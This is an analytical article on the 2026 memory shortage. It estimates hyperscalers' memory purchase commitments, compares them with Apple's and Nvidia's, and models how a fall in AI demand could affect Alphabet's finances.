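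Including the other makers raises the estimate considerably. Micron sold $31.3 billion of DRAM in the quarter to May, about a fifth of the industry's roughly $155 billion in the second calendar quarter. If the rest of the industry had contracts on the same scale relative to its sales, the total would be about $500 billion, or $560 billion with Sandisk. The proportion of DRAM under price ceilings makes that assumption reasonable, though some of the contracts may not be binding enough to count as purchase commitments. Phone makers, car makers and Nvidia would account for part of the total, so the four hyperscalers' share must be smaller.

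Estimates of memory's share of capex give a similar range. Deloitte's figures imply at least 15%, Arya put the share of AI infrastructure spending at about 35% in June, and TrendForce expects 47% for 2026. Applied to the commitments of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, these percentages give between $175 billion and $550 billion. Meta is excluded because most of its commitments are for rented computing. The range includes memory inside the servers and accelerators that the companies buy complete, so memory they have ordered directly would come to less. The result is also too high because the method counts electricity and content contracts as equipment.

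Alphabet counted variable contracts at their minimum in June and at their maximum in September. If the change applied to prices, a memory contract whose minimum price is half its maximum would have doubled in reported value without any new order. Alphabet's total rose by $113.4 billion that quarter, while the company probably paid for about $50 billion of earlier commitments. All additions, including new contracts and any increase from the counting change, therefore came to around $165 billion.

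That means Alphabet's memory contracts with price limits of this kind could not have been worth much more than $165 billion in June, or a fifth of its $811 billion. This maximum depends on the width of the price band, and would be about $245 billion if the floor were 60% of the ceiling. Fixed-price contracts would not have changed in value, so Alphabet could have had some in addition to this maximum.

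The estimate for the four companies' memory commitments is about $460 billion, using the higher figure for Alphabet, up to $32 billion for Microsoft and $50–60 billion for Meta, and counting all of Amazon's $130 billion as memory. This is on the high side for Alphabet and Amazon, but it could be too low for Meta, which may have signed contracts without restricting any cash. It also leaves out memory the companies ordered for delivery within a year.

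| Basis of the estimate, June 2026 | Memory, $ billion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Micron's and Sandisk's contracts | 160 | Leaves out Samsung and SK hynix, includes other customers |
| The same, scaled up to the industry | 560 | Includes many customers outside the tally |
| Memory's share of capex, without Meta | 175–550 | Includes memory inside complete servers |
| Limits from the buyers' accounts | About 460 | Relies on an assumed price band for Alphabet |

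The four companies had probably committed between $150 billion and $500 billion directly to memory, about a tenth to a third of the corrected total. The low end is uncertain because Micron and Sandisk have not said how much of their contracted revenue comes from these four buyers. Memory would make up more than half of the total only if Samsung and SK hynix had very large contracts, mostly with the same four companies.

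The amount has very likely grown since June. Micron's latest minimum and Sandisk's August figure of $91.1 billion for revenue still to come add up to about $240 billion, 50% more than the $160 billion from the start of the summer. Some of that growth came from customers who already had contracts and wanted more.

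## What the commitments mean for Apple, Nvidia and smaller buyers

Tom's Hardware compared Alphabet's $811 billion in commitments with Apple's $57 billion and asked whether chip and memory makers would keep planning their factories with Apple in mind. Most of the gap comes from the length of Alphabet's contracts. Over a year, Apple spends about as much making its products as Alphabet spends on capex.

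### The headline comparison

Apple's *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026) reports $57.0 billion in manufacturing purchase obligations, which cover components and the work of the companies that assemble its products. Nearly all of it is due within a year, because Apple replaces many of its products every year or two and has little reason to order parts years ahead. Its 2025 annual report described supply agreements that typically covered up to 150 days, according to Mint's *The Apple supply chain faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

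Suppose two companies each buy $60 billion of parts a year. One orders five months ahead and has $25 billion of commitments at any time. The other has just signed five-year contracts and reports $300 billion of commitments, twelve times as much, even though both companies buy the same amount each year.

Counting only what falls due within a year removes much of this distortion.

| $ billion, end of June 2026 | Total | Due within 12 months |
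|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 811.0 | 200.7 |
| Microsoft, purchase commitments | 194.1 | 169.0 |
| Apple, manufacturing only | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| Apple, with other purchase obligations | 86.3 | 65.4 |

The last row adds $29.3 billion in obligations that Apple lists separately and the August comparison left out. They are mostly non-cancellable and cover supplier arrangements, factory equipment, licensed content and intellectual property. Alphabet's total also includes content licences, so it is fairer to count Apple's too. On that basis, Alphabet owed about three times as much as Apple over the coming year, and Microsoft about two and a half times as much.

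Even this comparison probably makes Apple look smaller than it is. If Apple orders no more than about five months ahead, its near-term figure leaves out most of what it will buy later in the year, while Alphabet's contracts cover the whole period. Apple's products cost it $163.8 billion to make in the nine months to June. In the September quarter it sold $82.9 billion of products at a 37.2% gross margin, according to Financial Express' *Apple CEO John Ternus on India Sales* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Apple CEO Calls Memory Pricing Unprecedented*. That implies another $52 billion of costs and a fiscal-year total of about $216 billion, slightly more than the $195–205 billion of capex Alphabet expects for 2026. Not all of either amount goes to suppliers of chips and other hardware, but Apple is clearly still a very large buyer.

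Apple buys far less data-center equipment. It spent roughly $9 billion on all property and equipment in the fiscal year to September. Andrei Romanescu of the cloud company LumaDock told Observer that Apple runs much of its AI on customers' devices, which keeps its data-center spending small but adds the cost of the memory to every iPhone and Mac.

### Apple's commitments since June

Apple's manufacturing obligations barely changed between September 2025 and June 2026, then rose by more than half in one quarter. The first column comes from Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025), and the latest figures come from Observer.

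| Apple's manufacturing obligations, $ billion | September 27, 2025 | June 27, 2026 | September 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due within 12 months | 55.4 | 56.2 | 82.7 |
| Due later | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| Total | 56.2 | 57.0 | 89.7 |

Apple has not disclosed how much of the $33 billion rise in its commitments was for memory. When an analyst asked on November 2 whether Apple had signed a long-term supply agreement, its chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, did not confirm one, but said that Apple was working closely with memory suppliers and pointed to the increase, according to The Indian Express' *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite*. His answer suggests that memory was a large part of it.

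Higher memory prices alone could explain most of the rise in Apple's near-term obligations from a year earlier. Memory makes up more than 40% of a premium smartphone's component cost, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate in The Business Times' *Alphabet is burning cash. Samsung is collecting it* (2026). If memory also made up 40% of the $82.7 billion that Apple owed within a year, about $33 billion was for memory. Based on TrendForce's DRAM figures, the same chips would have cost about $6 billion a year earlier. The $27 billion difference matches the increase in Apple's obligations, so Apple may have ordered no more memory than before. A 40% share is probably too high, because the obligations also include assembly work. At 25%, price rises would account for about $17 billion.

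Prices don't explain the timing, however. DRAM contract prices had already more than quadrupled by the second quarter, while Apple's obligations stayed flat. TrendForce expected prices to rise only 13–18% in the third quarter. Apple may have had older agreements at lower prices that ran out over the summer. It may also have started ordering further ahead. The amount due after a year rose from $0.8 billion to $7.0 billion, and Mint notes that Apple's 2026 annual report no longer mentions 150 days.

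A large contract with Broadcom probably explains little of the $33 billion rise, though it is similar in size. In July, Apple announced a multi-year agreement for custom chips and wireless parts that it expected to exceed $30 billion, according to the transcript in Snell (2026), *One last time, this is Tim*. Much of a multi-year contract would fall due after the first year, but Apple's obligations beyond 12 months grew by only $6.2 billion. The rest of the contract may be among Apple's other purchase obligations, or it may not yet be a firm commitment.

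Apple has also been stockpiling. Its component inventories rose from $2.1 billion to $10.4 billion over the fiscal year, and the amount its manufacturers owed it for parts rose by $6.7 billion. Some of this is again due to higher prices. Apple has still ordered far less than a year's supplies in advance. Wall Street analysts expect its cost of sales to approach $250 billion in fiscal 2027, three times its near-term obligations.

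### What memory costs Apple

On his last earnings call as chief executive, in July, Tim Cook warned of a "hundred year flood" in memory prices, according to Fortune's *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* (2026). His successor, John Ternus, called the prices "unprecedented" in November and expected them to rise further after the December quarter.

US tariff refunds hid some of the damage to Apple's gross margin. Excluding them, the margin was about 48.1% in the June quarter and 46.9% in the September quarter. Apple expects 45–46% in the December quarter, mainly because of memory costs and partly because of the cost of running its new Siri AI. Its margin for all of fiscal 2025 was 46.9%, so it has coped well so far with a fivefold rise in DRAM prices. But it was still using some memory bought at lower prices, and Ternus said this benefit would fade.

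Apple is passing part of the cost on to customers. It raised the US price of its basic 14-inch MacBook Pro by $300 in June, to $1,999, and the starting price of the iPhone 17 by $100 in September, to $899. Its chief financial officer, Kevan Parekh, said it was too early to judge the effect on demand. Macs and iPads had remained in short supply since the increases, which makes it hard to tell how many buyers the higher prices put off.

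### Nvidia's commitments

Nvidia is in some ways a better comparison for Apple than Alphabet is, because Apple and Nvidia both buy parts for products they sell. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026, the figure in the August article, to $279 billion by July 26 and $390 billion by October 25.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the increase to $279 billion was "primarily related to the procurement of memory", Asianet Newsable reported. Nvidia also gave multi-year memory purchases as the main reason for the next increase, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). If memory accounted for more than half of each increase, Nvidia added at least $135 billion of memory commitments in six months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*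 (2026) attributes all of the first increase to memory, while Kress attributed only most of it. Nvidia's commitments also cover chip production and packaging.

The payments are due much sooner than most of Alphabet's. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the schedule by Nvidia's fiscal years, which end in late January.

| Nvidia's supply commitments at October 25, 2026 | $ billion |
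|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 (to January 2027) | 69 |
| Fiscal 2028 | 203 |
| Fiscal 2029 | 92 |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | 26 |
| Total | 390 |

If Nvidia spreads its fiscal 2028 payments evenly, about $220 billion is due in the 12 months from October. That is slightly more than Alphabet's $213.4 billion for the year from September, and more than two and a half times Apple's $82.7 billion.

Nvidia has promised to buy almost everything it expects to need next year. It forecasts sales growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028 and a gross margin of 72–73%, which together imply costs of about $204 billion. Its commitments for that year are $203 billion. The payments and costs don't match exactly, because Nvidia pays for some parts well before it sells the products containing them. In the quarter to January, for example, it owes suppliers $69 billion, while its forecasts imply a cost of sales of only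 $37 billion.

Nvidia orders this far ahead because memory limits how much it can sell. In August, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that demand would support growth of much more than 70% in fiscal 2028 but supply would not. Until now, Nvidia has been a smaller buyer than Apple. Its cost of sales was about $29 billion in the October quarter, compared with about $52 billion for Apple's products in the September quarter. Nvidia's commitments suggest that it will roughly catch up over the next year.

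Nvidia faces higher memory prices despite its size. In August, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions" for memory and said the increases had exceeded the company's expectations, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'* (2026). Nvidia has been honoring the prices in its customers' existing orders, so it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% in the October quarter to 71–72% in the next. It plans to charge more in fiscal 2028, when hyperscalers will start to pay for more of the memory inside its accelerators.

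Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's total commitments at $540 billion. That appears to be the $390 billion plus $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies and up to $118 billion of guarantees. Nvidia will owe money under the guarantees only if its partners default, and it had made no such payments by November. The total seems to omit $102 billion that Nvidia has promised for cloud services and data-center leases.

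### Counting the same memory twice

Morgan Stanley added Nvidia's commitments to those of the hyperscalers, which can count the same memory twice. In August, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud division would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs, CIO Dive reported. If Amazon has placed a firm order, the HBM in those GPUs is part of both companies' commitments.

For example, if a hyperscaler ordered $100 million of accelerators and Nvidia ordered $20 million of HBM to make them, the two commitments would add up to $120 million, but the hyperscaler would receive only $100 million of equipment. The commitments are separate, so Nvidia would still owe the memory maker $20 million if the hyperscaler backed out.

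Nvidia's commitments and the hyperscalers' could overlap by as much as $200 billion. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in the October quarter, or 52% of its sales. If they take the same share of what Nvidia makes from the parts it has on order, about $200 billion of the $390 billion is for their data centers. The true overlap is probably smaller, because it includes only products that the hyperscalers have already promised to buy and that count towards their published totals. Amazon's total, for example, excludes cancellable orders. Adding Nvidia's $390 billion to the $1.9 trillion in Bloomberg's October count would give about $2.3 trillion, with up to 9% of it counted twice.

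Aasholm's $1.97 trillion figure leaves out Nvidia, so it does not have this problem. The estimate that the four hyperscalers had committed $150–500 billion directly to memory does not have it either. That estimate does not include Nvidia's memory contracts.

### Whether suppliers still plan around Apple

Memory makers don't publish a ranking of their customers, so the evidence that Apple's standing has slipped is indirect. The best evidence is that Apple cannot get enough parts. In July, Apple expected supply constraints to worsen significantly and to affect iPhones, Macs and iPads. In November, Khan said memory would be the main constraint on Macs and iPads in the December quarter.

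But Khan also said demand had been higher than Apple expected. A company that orders a few months ahead and then sells more than it planned will struggle to get extra memory in a shortage, even if its suppliers value it highly. Nvidia is also short of memory.

Apple has also grown quickly during the shortage. In *He admit it!*, Snell (2026) reports that iPhone revenue rose by around 20% in each of the four quarters of fiscal 2026 and that Apple sold more Macs than in any previous year. Price rises contributed to the revenue growth, but the Mac record is for units sold. Apple could hardly have managed this if memory makers had given its orders the lowest priority.

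Apple's position looks stronger at TSMC. Its newest iPhone and Mac processors use TSMC's latest 2-nanometer process, and Khan said that shortages of advanced chips were easing as more of Apple's products moved to that process. Apple is still short of some chips, but TSMC has clearly made room for it on the newest production lines.

Suppliers have good reasons to keep Apple as a customer. It had $147 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June, so it could easily afford the deposits that memory makers now ask for. Phone and laptop sales also depend less on AI spending than server sales do. And Apple tends to stock up on memory when prices are near their lowest, as it did in the 2022–2023 slump. Memory makers most need customers at those times, even if they are selling at a loss.

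Hyperscalers and Nvidia promise to buy large amounts years ahead, which makes their demand easier for suppliers to plan for. Memory makers are therefore probably designing most of their new capacity for AI. The bigger change for Apple so far is its loss of bargaining power. Memory makers once competed for its orders, but now it pays the market price, raises its own prices and accepts lower margins.

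Tom's Hardware based its question about Apple's future on commitments that had hardly changed. In the September quarter, however, Apple's manufacturing obligations grew by 57%, while Alphabet's commitments grew by 14%. Most of Apple's new commitments still run for less than a year, so they do little to help a memory maker decide whether to build a factory that would open in 2028.

### Buyers without long contracts

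Smaller companies are trying to reserve memory too. Nikolaos Florous, who follows the memory market, says in Evertiq's *It's gotten worse* (2026) that they increasingly want agreements lasting six months to two years. They used to fall back on the spot market, where buyers pay the going price for immediate delivery, but more of the supply now goes to customers with contracts.

A small manufacturer would struggle to meet the terms of the longest contracts. Micron's and Sandisk's customers provide security worth about a fifth of their minimum purchases. On a five-year contract, that is roughly the price of a year's worth of memory, and the buyer must pay much of it in cash long before selling the products that will use the memory.

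PC makers that can get memory still have to pay more for it. TrendForce expects contract prices for PC DRAM to rise 13–18% in the fourth quarter of 2026, slightly more than the 10–15% it forecasts for conventional DRAM as a whole. If memory makes up 40% of a device's component cost, a 15% rise in memory prices increases the total component cost by 6% in three months. TrendForce reported on November 11 that higher retail prices were already reducing PC sales in Asia and Europe, and that some manufacturers were reconsidering how much memory to buy for next year.

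Makers of industrial equipment, cars and aircraft often depend on older memory such as DDR3 and DDR4, which the three big manufacturers have little reason to produce while newer products earn more. Micron is expanding DDR4 production in Virginia, but Florous expects this to help only certain customers in the United States. The Taiwanese makers Nanya and Winbond are gaining market share but can't make enough to fill the gap. Florous advises companies to give the price and availability of memory as much weight as technical requirements from the start of a product's design.

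## What happens if demand for AI falls short

If sales are weak, a company that orders parts a few months ahead, as Apple mostly does, can order less, but one that has promised to keep buying until 2031 has fewer options. How much a fall in demand would hurt a company with such a long commitment depends on which contracts it could get out of and whether its own customers kept paying.

### How hard the commitments are to escape

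The published totals combine orders that a buyer could drop at little cost with contracts that would bind it through a slump.

| Type of commitment | What happens if the buyer no longer wants it |
|---|---|
| Cancellable open order | The buyer cancels, perhaps for a fee |
| Non-cancellable order | The buyer takes delivery anyway, or pays the supplier to release it |
| Long energy contract | The buyer pays for the agreed minimum, or pays a termination fee |
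| Multi-year memory contract with a deposit | The buyer pays for each year's volume; if it refuses, it loses part of the deposit and still owes the rest |
| Signed data-center lease | The buyer pays rent for the full term, or finds another tenant |

Most of Alphabet's total is binding. The company disclosed $811.0 billion in commitments as of June 30 and described $707.0 billion of that, or 87%, as "fixed or guaranteed". The rest included open purchase orders, some of which Alphabet could probably cancel.

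At the end of July 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company could slow its purchases of equipment such as GPUs if demand for AI computing weakened. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital."

The companies' accounts largely support what their executives said. Microsoft had only $25.1 billion of purchase commitments due after June 2027, so it could slow its buying within about a year. Amazon's equipment agreements require it to pay $25.2 billion in 2028, about a ninth of its capital budget for 2026. But Amazon's total has roughly doubled since Jassy spoke. Microsoft would also owe rent under its $329.1 billion of future leases even if it bought no servers for the buildings.

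Chris Bryant's column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, quoted both executives but argued that memory is an exception. Hyperscalers try not to order too many processors in advance when they have the choice. Memory makers have more customers than they can supply, so they can insist on multi-year commitments, with deposits and guarantees that make it "punitive" to back out. Meta's restricted cash, for example, stays locked up until the company meets purchase obligations between 2028 and 2030. Oracle has $19 billion of unconditional five-year commitments for "cloud infrastructure assets". Neither company has said that these contracts are for memory.

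Axios notes that the companies could in theory renegotiate their commitments. Even a binding contract can change if both sides agree, and a memory maker might accept smaller deliveries for a while to keep a customer it will need in the next decade.

### Long contracts in earlier slumps

The memory industry has few precedents because its contracts used to be short. The solar industry's contracts for polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make solar cells, are a closer match.

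In the mid-2000s, solar companies ran short of polysilicon and signed supply contracts, some lasting a decade or more, often at fixed prices and with part of the money paid in advance. The spot price passed $400 a kilogram in 2008. New factories then opened, many of them in China, and by the end of 2012 the price had fallen below $20.

Some buyers paid to end their contracts. In 2006, the Chinese solar panel maker Suntech agreed to buy $5–6 billion of silicon wafers over ten years from MEMC, an American supplier. In 2011, it paid MEMC $120 million to end the contract.

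Hemlock, an American polysilicon maker, agreed to a temporary price cut for a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld, but later sued for the payments due under take-or-pay contracts that ran to 2019. The buyer argued that Chinese subsidies had upset the market so badly that the contracts no longer made sense. A US court disagreed and awarded Hemlock almost $800 million, including interest. An appeals court upheld the award in August 2017, in *Hemlock Semiconductor v. SolarWorld*. SolarWorld had filed for insolvency three months earlier, so Hemlock had little chance of collecting the full amount.

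The collapse in prices did not excuse SolarWorld from paying, but Hemlock's court victory was worth only as much as SolarWorld could pay. Hyperscalers can pay far more, so a take-or-pay clause is worth more to Micron or Sandisk than it was to Hemlock.

Most of the large memory contracts of 2026 also let the price fall with the market until it reaches a floor, so buyers have less reason to break them than solar companies had. But Micron's floor is probably two to three times what buyers paid before the shortage. If market prices returned to their earlier level, hyperscalers would be stuck paying far more than the market price, as SolarWorld was, though the burden would be smaller relative to their income. The most likely result is a compromise in which the buyer takes less each year and the contract runs for longer, because a supplier that depends on a handful of very large customers has little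 to gain from suing one of them.

### What customers have promised to pay

Hyperscalers have their own contracts with the businesses that rent their computing. Google Cloud's backlog rose from $514 billion at the end of June to $561 billion at the end of September. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a backlog of $578 billion in September, more than double the figure a year earlier. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $678 billion in June.

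At their third-quarter revenue rates, Google Cloud would take more than four and a half years to earn revenue equal to its backlog, and AWS would take just over three. Since the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet's backlog has included contracts of a year or less, which the definition in its older FAQ excluded.

Alphabet's backlog covers its supplier commitments for the next two years much better than its later ones, for which it is relying mostly on sales it has not yet made. ServerNews reports that the company expects to earn more than 55% of Google Cloud's backlog within 24 months, which leaves at most about $250 billion for the period after September 2028. If Alphabet's payments to suppliers are spread evenly through 2031, it will owe them about $540 billion in that period. Google can sign new customers before then, and its advertising business will pay for some of the equipment, but the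 cloud revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and buildings.

A few AI companies account for much of the backlog. Anthropic's $114.5 billion agreement with Google Cloud equals about a fifth of the division's total backlog. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its commercial backlog, which was then $625 billion. Amazon (2026) lists OpenAI and Meta among the customers that signed new AWS agreements in the third quarter. According to Rijo, another $16.8 billion of Google's backlog comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake.

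These customers differ in how well they could withstand a slump. Meta has a large advertising business and could keep paying for cloud capacity it did not need, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on demand for AI. Bryant points out that hyperscalers would have to go on paying their suppliers even if cheaper open-source models displaced Claude and ChatGPT. Because several hyperscalers sell to the same AI companies, one customer's failure could damage more than one backlog.

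Alphabet warns in its June filing that if customers or partners do not meet their obligations, it could go unpaid and be left with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

For now, demand exceeds what the companies can supply. Pichai (2026) said in July's *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google was still short of computing capacity and that existing cloud customers were using over 50% more than they had committed to. He described demand as spread across products, customers, industries and regions. Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as soon as it was ready. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

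This is strong evidence that hyperscalers will use the hardware and memory they receive in the next year or so. It is weaker evidence about demand in 2030, partly because customers may reserve more computing than they need during a shortage, just as memory buyers may over-order.

### Free cash flow and new financing

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capex. Alphabet's free cash flow has turned negative because its capex has more than doubled in a year while its operating cash flow has fallen.

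| Alphabet, $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 39.0 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. In the third quarter, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine, without which its free cash flow would have been about −$3.9 billion.

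Alphabet's free cash flow will probably be much worse in the fourth quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that the company has to spend another $63–73 billion to meet its capex plan for the year. If its operations generate as much cash as they did in the third quarter, the outflow will be $21–31 billion. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027.

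Meta's free cash flow fell to $784 million in the second quarter, after averaging about $12 billion over the previous eight quarters. *The limits to Meta's AI ambitions* (Nusca, 2026) included a forecast that this would be Meta's last positive quarter of the year, assuming capex of at least $39 billion a quarter and operating cash flow of about $32 billion. Meta's third-quarter capex was $34.9 billion, so with the same operating cash flow, the outflow would have been only about $3 billion. But to reach its full-year capex range, Meta would need to spend $49–59 billion in the fourth quarter, which would mean an outflow of $17–27 billion.

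Amazon had the largest free cash outflow of the three over a full year. In the twelve months to September, its operations generated $168.3 billion, but its free cash flow was −$42.4 billion, compared with $14.8 billion a year earlier.

These figures do not mean that the businesses are losing money. Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% in the third quarter. But a company whose capital spending already exceeds its operating cash flow has to use its savings or raise outside money to increase that spending.

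In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet raised about $147 billion, roughly $85 billion by borrowing and $62 billion by issuing shares, including $10 billion of shares sold to the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway. Its long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $125.1 billion, and one of the new bonds does not mature until 2126. Alphabet bought back no shares, after spending $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025.

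Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that Alphabet raised $84.8 billion in equity in June. Alphabet had received only $49.6 billion by June 30, so the higher figure probably includes shares it planned to sell later.

Alphabet raised far more than the roughly $5 billion it needed to cover its negative free cash flow over the nine months. It spent about $56 billion in the first half on acquisitions and stakes in private companies. Much of the rest went into reserves, which will help pay for equipment it has already ordered. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted by Gerut, called this a problem of how to pay for the expansion rather than a lack of demand. The debt is not yet a heavy burden. Alphabet's interest expense was $1.3 billion in the second quarter, when its operating profit was $40.8 billion.

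Alphabet may not be able to rely on all of its reserves if demand for AI falls short. It held $265.1 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK. Three months earlier it held $242.5 billion, including $80.0 billion of SpaceX stock that it could not yet freely sell. SpaceX has an AI business, so a slump in AI could reduce the value of this stock just when Alphabet needed the money. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic would probably lose value too.

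### Whether the accounts hide a risk

A purchase commitment stays off the balance sheet until delivery because neither side has yet done its part. If a company recorded a $10 billion liability for memory due in 2029, it would also have to record its right to receive that memory as a $10 billion asset. Its balance sheet would look larger, but its net worth would be the same. Accountants treat backlog similarly, so a cloud company does not record customers' future payments as an asset until it has provided the computing.

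This reasoning holds only if the goods are worth what the buyer agreed to pay. If the market price fell far below the contract's minimum price, the buyer would have lost money before anything arrived. US accounting rules generally require a company to record such a loss immediately on firm orders for inventory, but have no equally general rule for equipment it will use itself. Alphabet might therefore report an immediate loss on parts for TPU systems it planned to sell, while a similar loss on memory for its own data centers could take years to show up in its profits, mostly through depreciation.

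Rating agencies usually count long-term leases as debt but leave out equipment purchases. Bryant considers this fair because the equipment has not arrived and earns no revenue yet, but the same is true of an unfinished data center. A better reason is that rent continues for many years, like loan payments, while a buyer normally pays for equipment around the time it arrives. A five-year take-or-pay contract is somewhere in between, so leaving it out of debt is harder to justify than leaving out an ordinary order.

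Morgan Stanley raised a different concern in the analysis that Axios reported, which is that suppliers and data-center developers can borrow against a hyperscaler's promise to pay. For example, a bank will lend more readily to a developer with a signed 15-year lease from Microsoft, because Microsoft is likely to pay the rent. The developer then builds the data center before Microsoft has paid anything or recorded a liability. The loan appears in the developer's accounts, although it depends on Microsoft's credit.

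The developer owes the loan, so adding it to Microsoft's lease commitment would count much of the same money twice. But losses could still spread. If a hyperscaler persuaded a supplier to accept a smaller contract, the supplier would have less income to repay its lenders. Even a reduction that is minor for the hyperscaler could be serious for a heavily indebted developer.

Critics are right that the companies' balance sheets understate their commitments. Morgan Stanley estimated that the seven companies it studied had about $770 billion of debt and leases on their balance sheets, and nearly four times as much in commitments off them. Investors have started to notice these commitments. Bryant reported in July that the cost of insuring the companies' debt against default had risen, though he attributed part of the increase to trouble at a hedge fund.

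Still, recording every order as debt would make the accounts less informative, because it would treat a server due next month like money already borrowed and spent. The stronger complaint is that the notes to the accounts leave out important details. Meta and Amazon list payments by year. Alphabet, which has the largest commitments, gives the amount due within a year and roughly when it expects to pay most of the rest. None of the three discloses how much is for memory or how far the price could fall, so outsiders can only estimate what the companies would have to pay in a slump.

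### A shortfall in 2028

A worked example shows how a slump could affect Alphabet. The assumptions are simple and partly invented:

- Alphabet plans capex of $300 billion in 2028, about what analysts expect for 2027, and this would increase its computing capacity by 50%.
- Demand for that computing grows by only 20%, so it ends the year 20% below plan.
- Contracts that Alphabet had signed by September 2026 require $167 billion of payments in 2028, of which $160 billion is for hardware and $7 billion for energy and content. Alphabet has signed no others since.
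- A quarter of the hardware is memory, and its price can fall to half of the amount in the contract total.
- Rent on data centers that had not opened by September 2026 comes to $9 billion a year, which spreads the $130.5 billion of leases over about 15 years.

If demand falls 20% short, Alphabet needs 60% less new equipment, or $120 billion instead of $300 billion, because it already owns most of the capacity it requires. Orders for equipment can therefore collapse even while customers use more computing than the year before.

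| Payments in 2028, $ billion | Planned | After the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware under contract | 160 | 140 |
| Equipment and buildings not under contract | 140 | 20 |
| Energy and content under contract | 7 | 7 |
| Rent on new data centers | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 316 | 176 |

Alphabet saves $120 billion by dropping plans it had not signed contracts for, and uses the remaining $20 billion to finish buildings already under construction. It saves another $20 billion because the price of memory falls to the lowest level allowed under contract. But it still has to accept all the hardware under contract, including $40 billion worth, at planned prices, that it doesn't need.

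Alphabet could afford this. Its capex would be $160 billion, and its operations generated about $180 billion of cash in the year to September 2026. If the slump cut that cash flow by a quarter, to about $135 billion, Alphabet would be about $25 billion short for the year, which it could cover from its reserves.

A long slump would be much more expensive than a single bad year. The next table shows the value of the unneeded equipment Alphabet would have if it bought only the contracted hardware each year. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the replacement of old servers and uses the planned prices for all equipment.

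| Unneeded equipment at year-end, $ billion | Demand grows 20% a year after 2028 | Grows 10% a year | Stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2029 | 56 | 128 | 200 |
| 2030 | 43 | 209 | 360 |
| 2031 | 0 | 282 | 520 |

If demand grows 20% a year, it catches up by the end of 2031 and the contracts are about the right size. If demand stops growing, Alphabet ends up with $520 billion of equipment it cannot use. The real surplus would be smaller, since Alphabet would replace worn-out servers with the new ones and would probably renegotiate long before 2031. But the example suggests that Alphabet is betting on several more years of growth, and that one weak year would not ruin it.

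If Alphabet had surplus hardware, it could retire old servers early, which would save electricity, or give its own researchers and services more computing. Google Cloud could cut prices, and some customers would then use more, though existing customers might demand the lower price too. Alphabet could also sell more TPUs as complete systems, but a slump would leave other companies with spare equipment too.

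If demand fell short, Alphabet could resell unused ordinary DRAM and solid-state drives to other companies, provided its contracts allowed it. A TPU that TSMC has made to Google's design has no obvious buyer outside Google and its customers. Alphabet would therefore do best to delay deliveries before its suppliers turned wafers into finished chips. According to its filing, the amounts it owes can change with the expected timing of deliveries.

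The loss might instead fall on Google's customers. If Anthropic had reserved computing from Google and did not need it, Anthropic would still have to pay, just as Google would have to pay Micron. Google would receive that revenue even if the servers sat idle, and would bear the loss only if its customers ran out of money or persuaded it to change their contracts.

Alphabet has guaranteed data center leases for AI companies and could have to pay up to $98.5 billion if they defaulted. It could take over the buildings or, in some cases, pay a fee to end the guarantee. An extra data center would help make up for the payments during a shortage, but in a slump Alphabet would be taking on more space when it already had servers it could not use.
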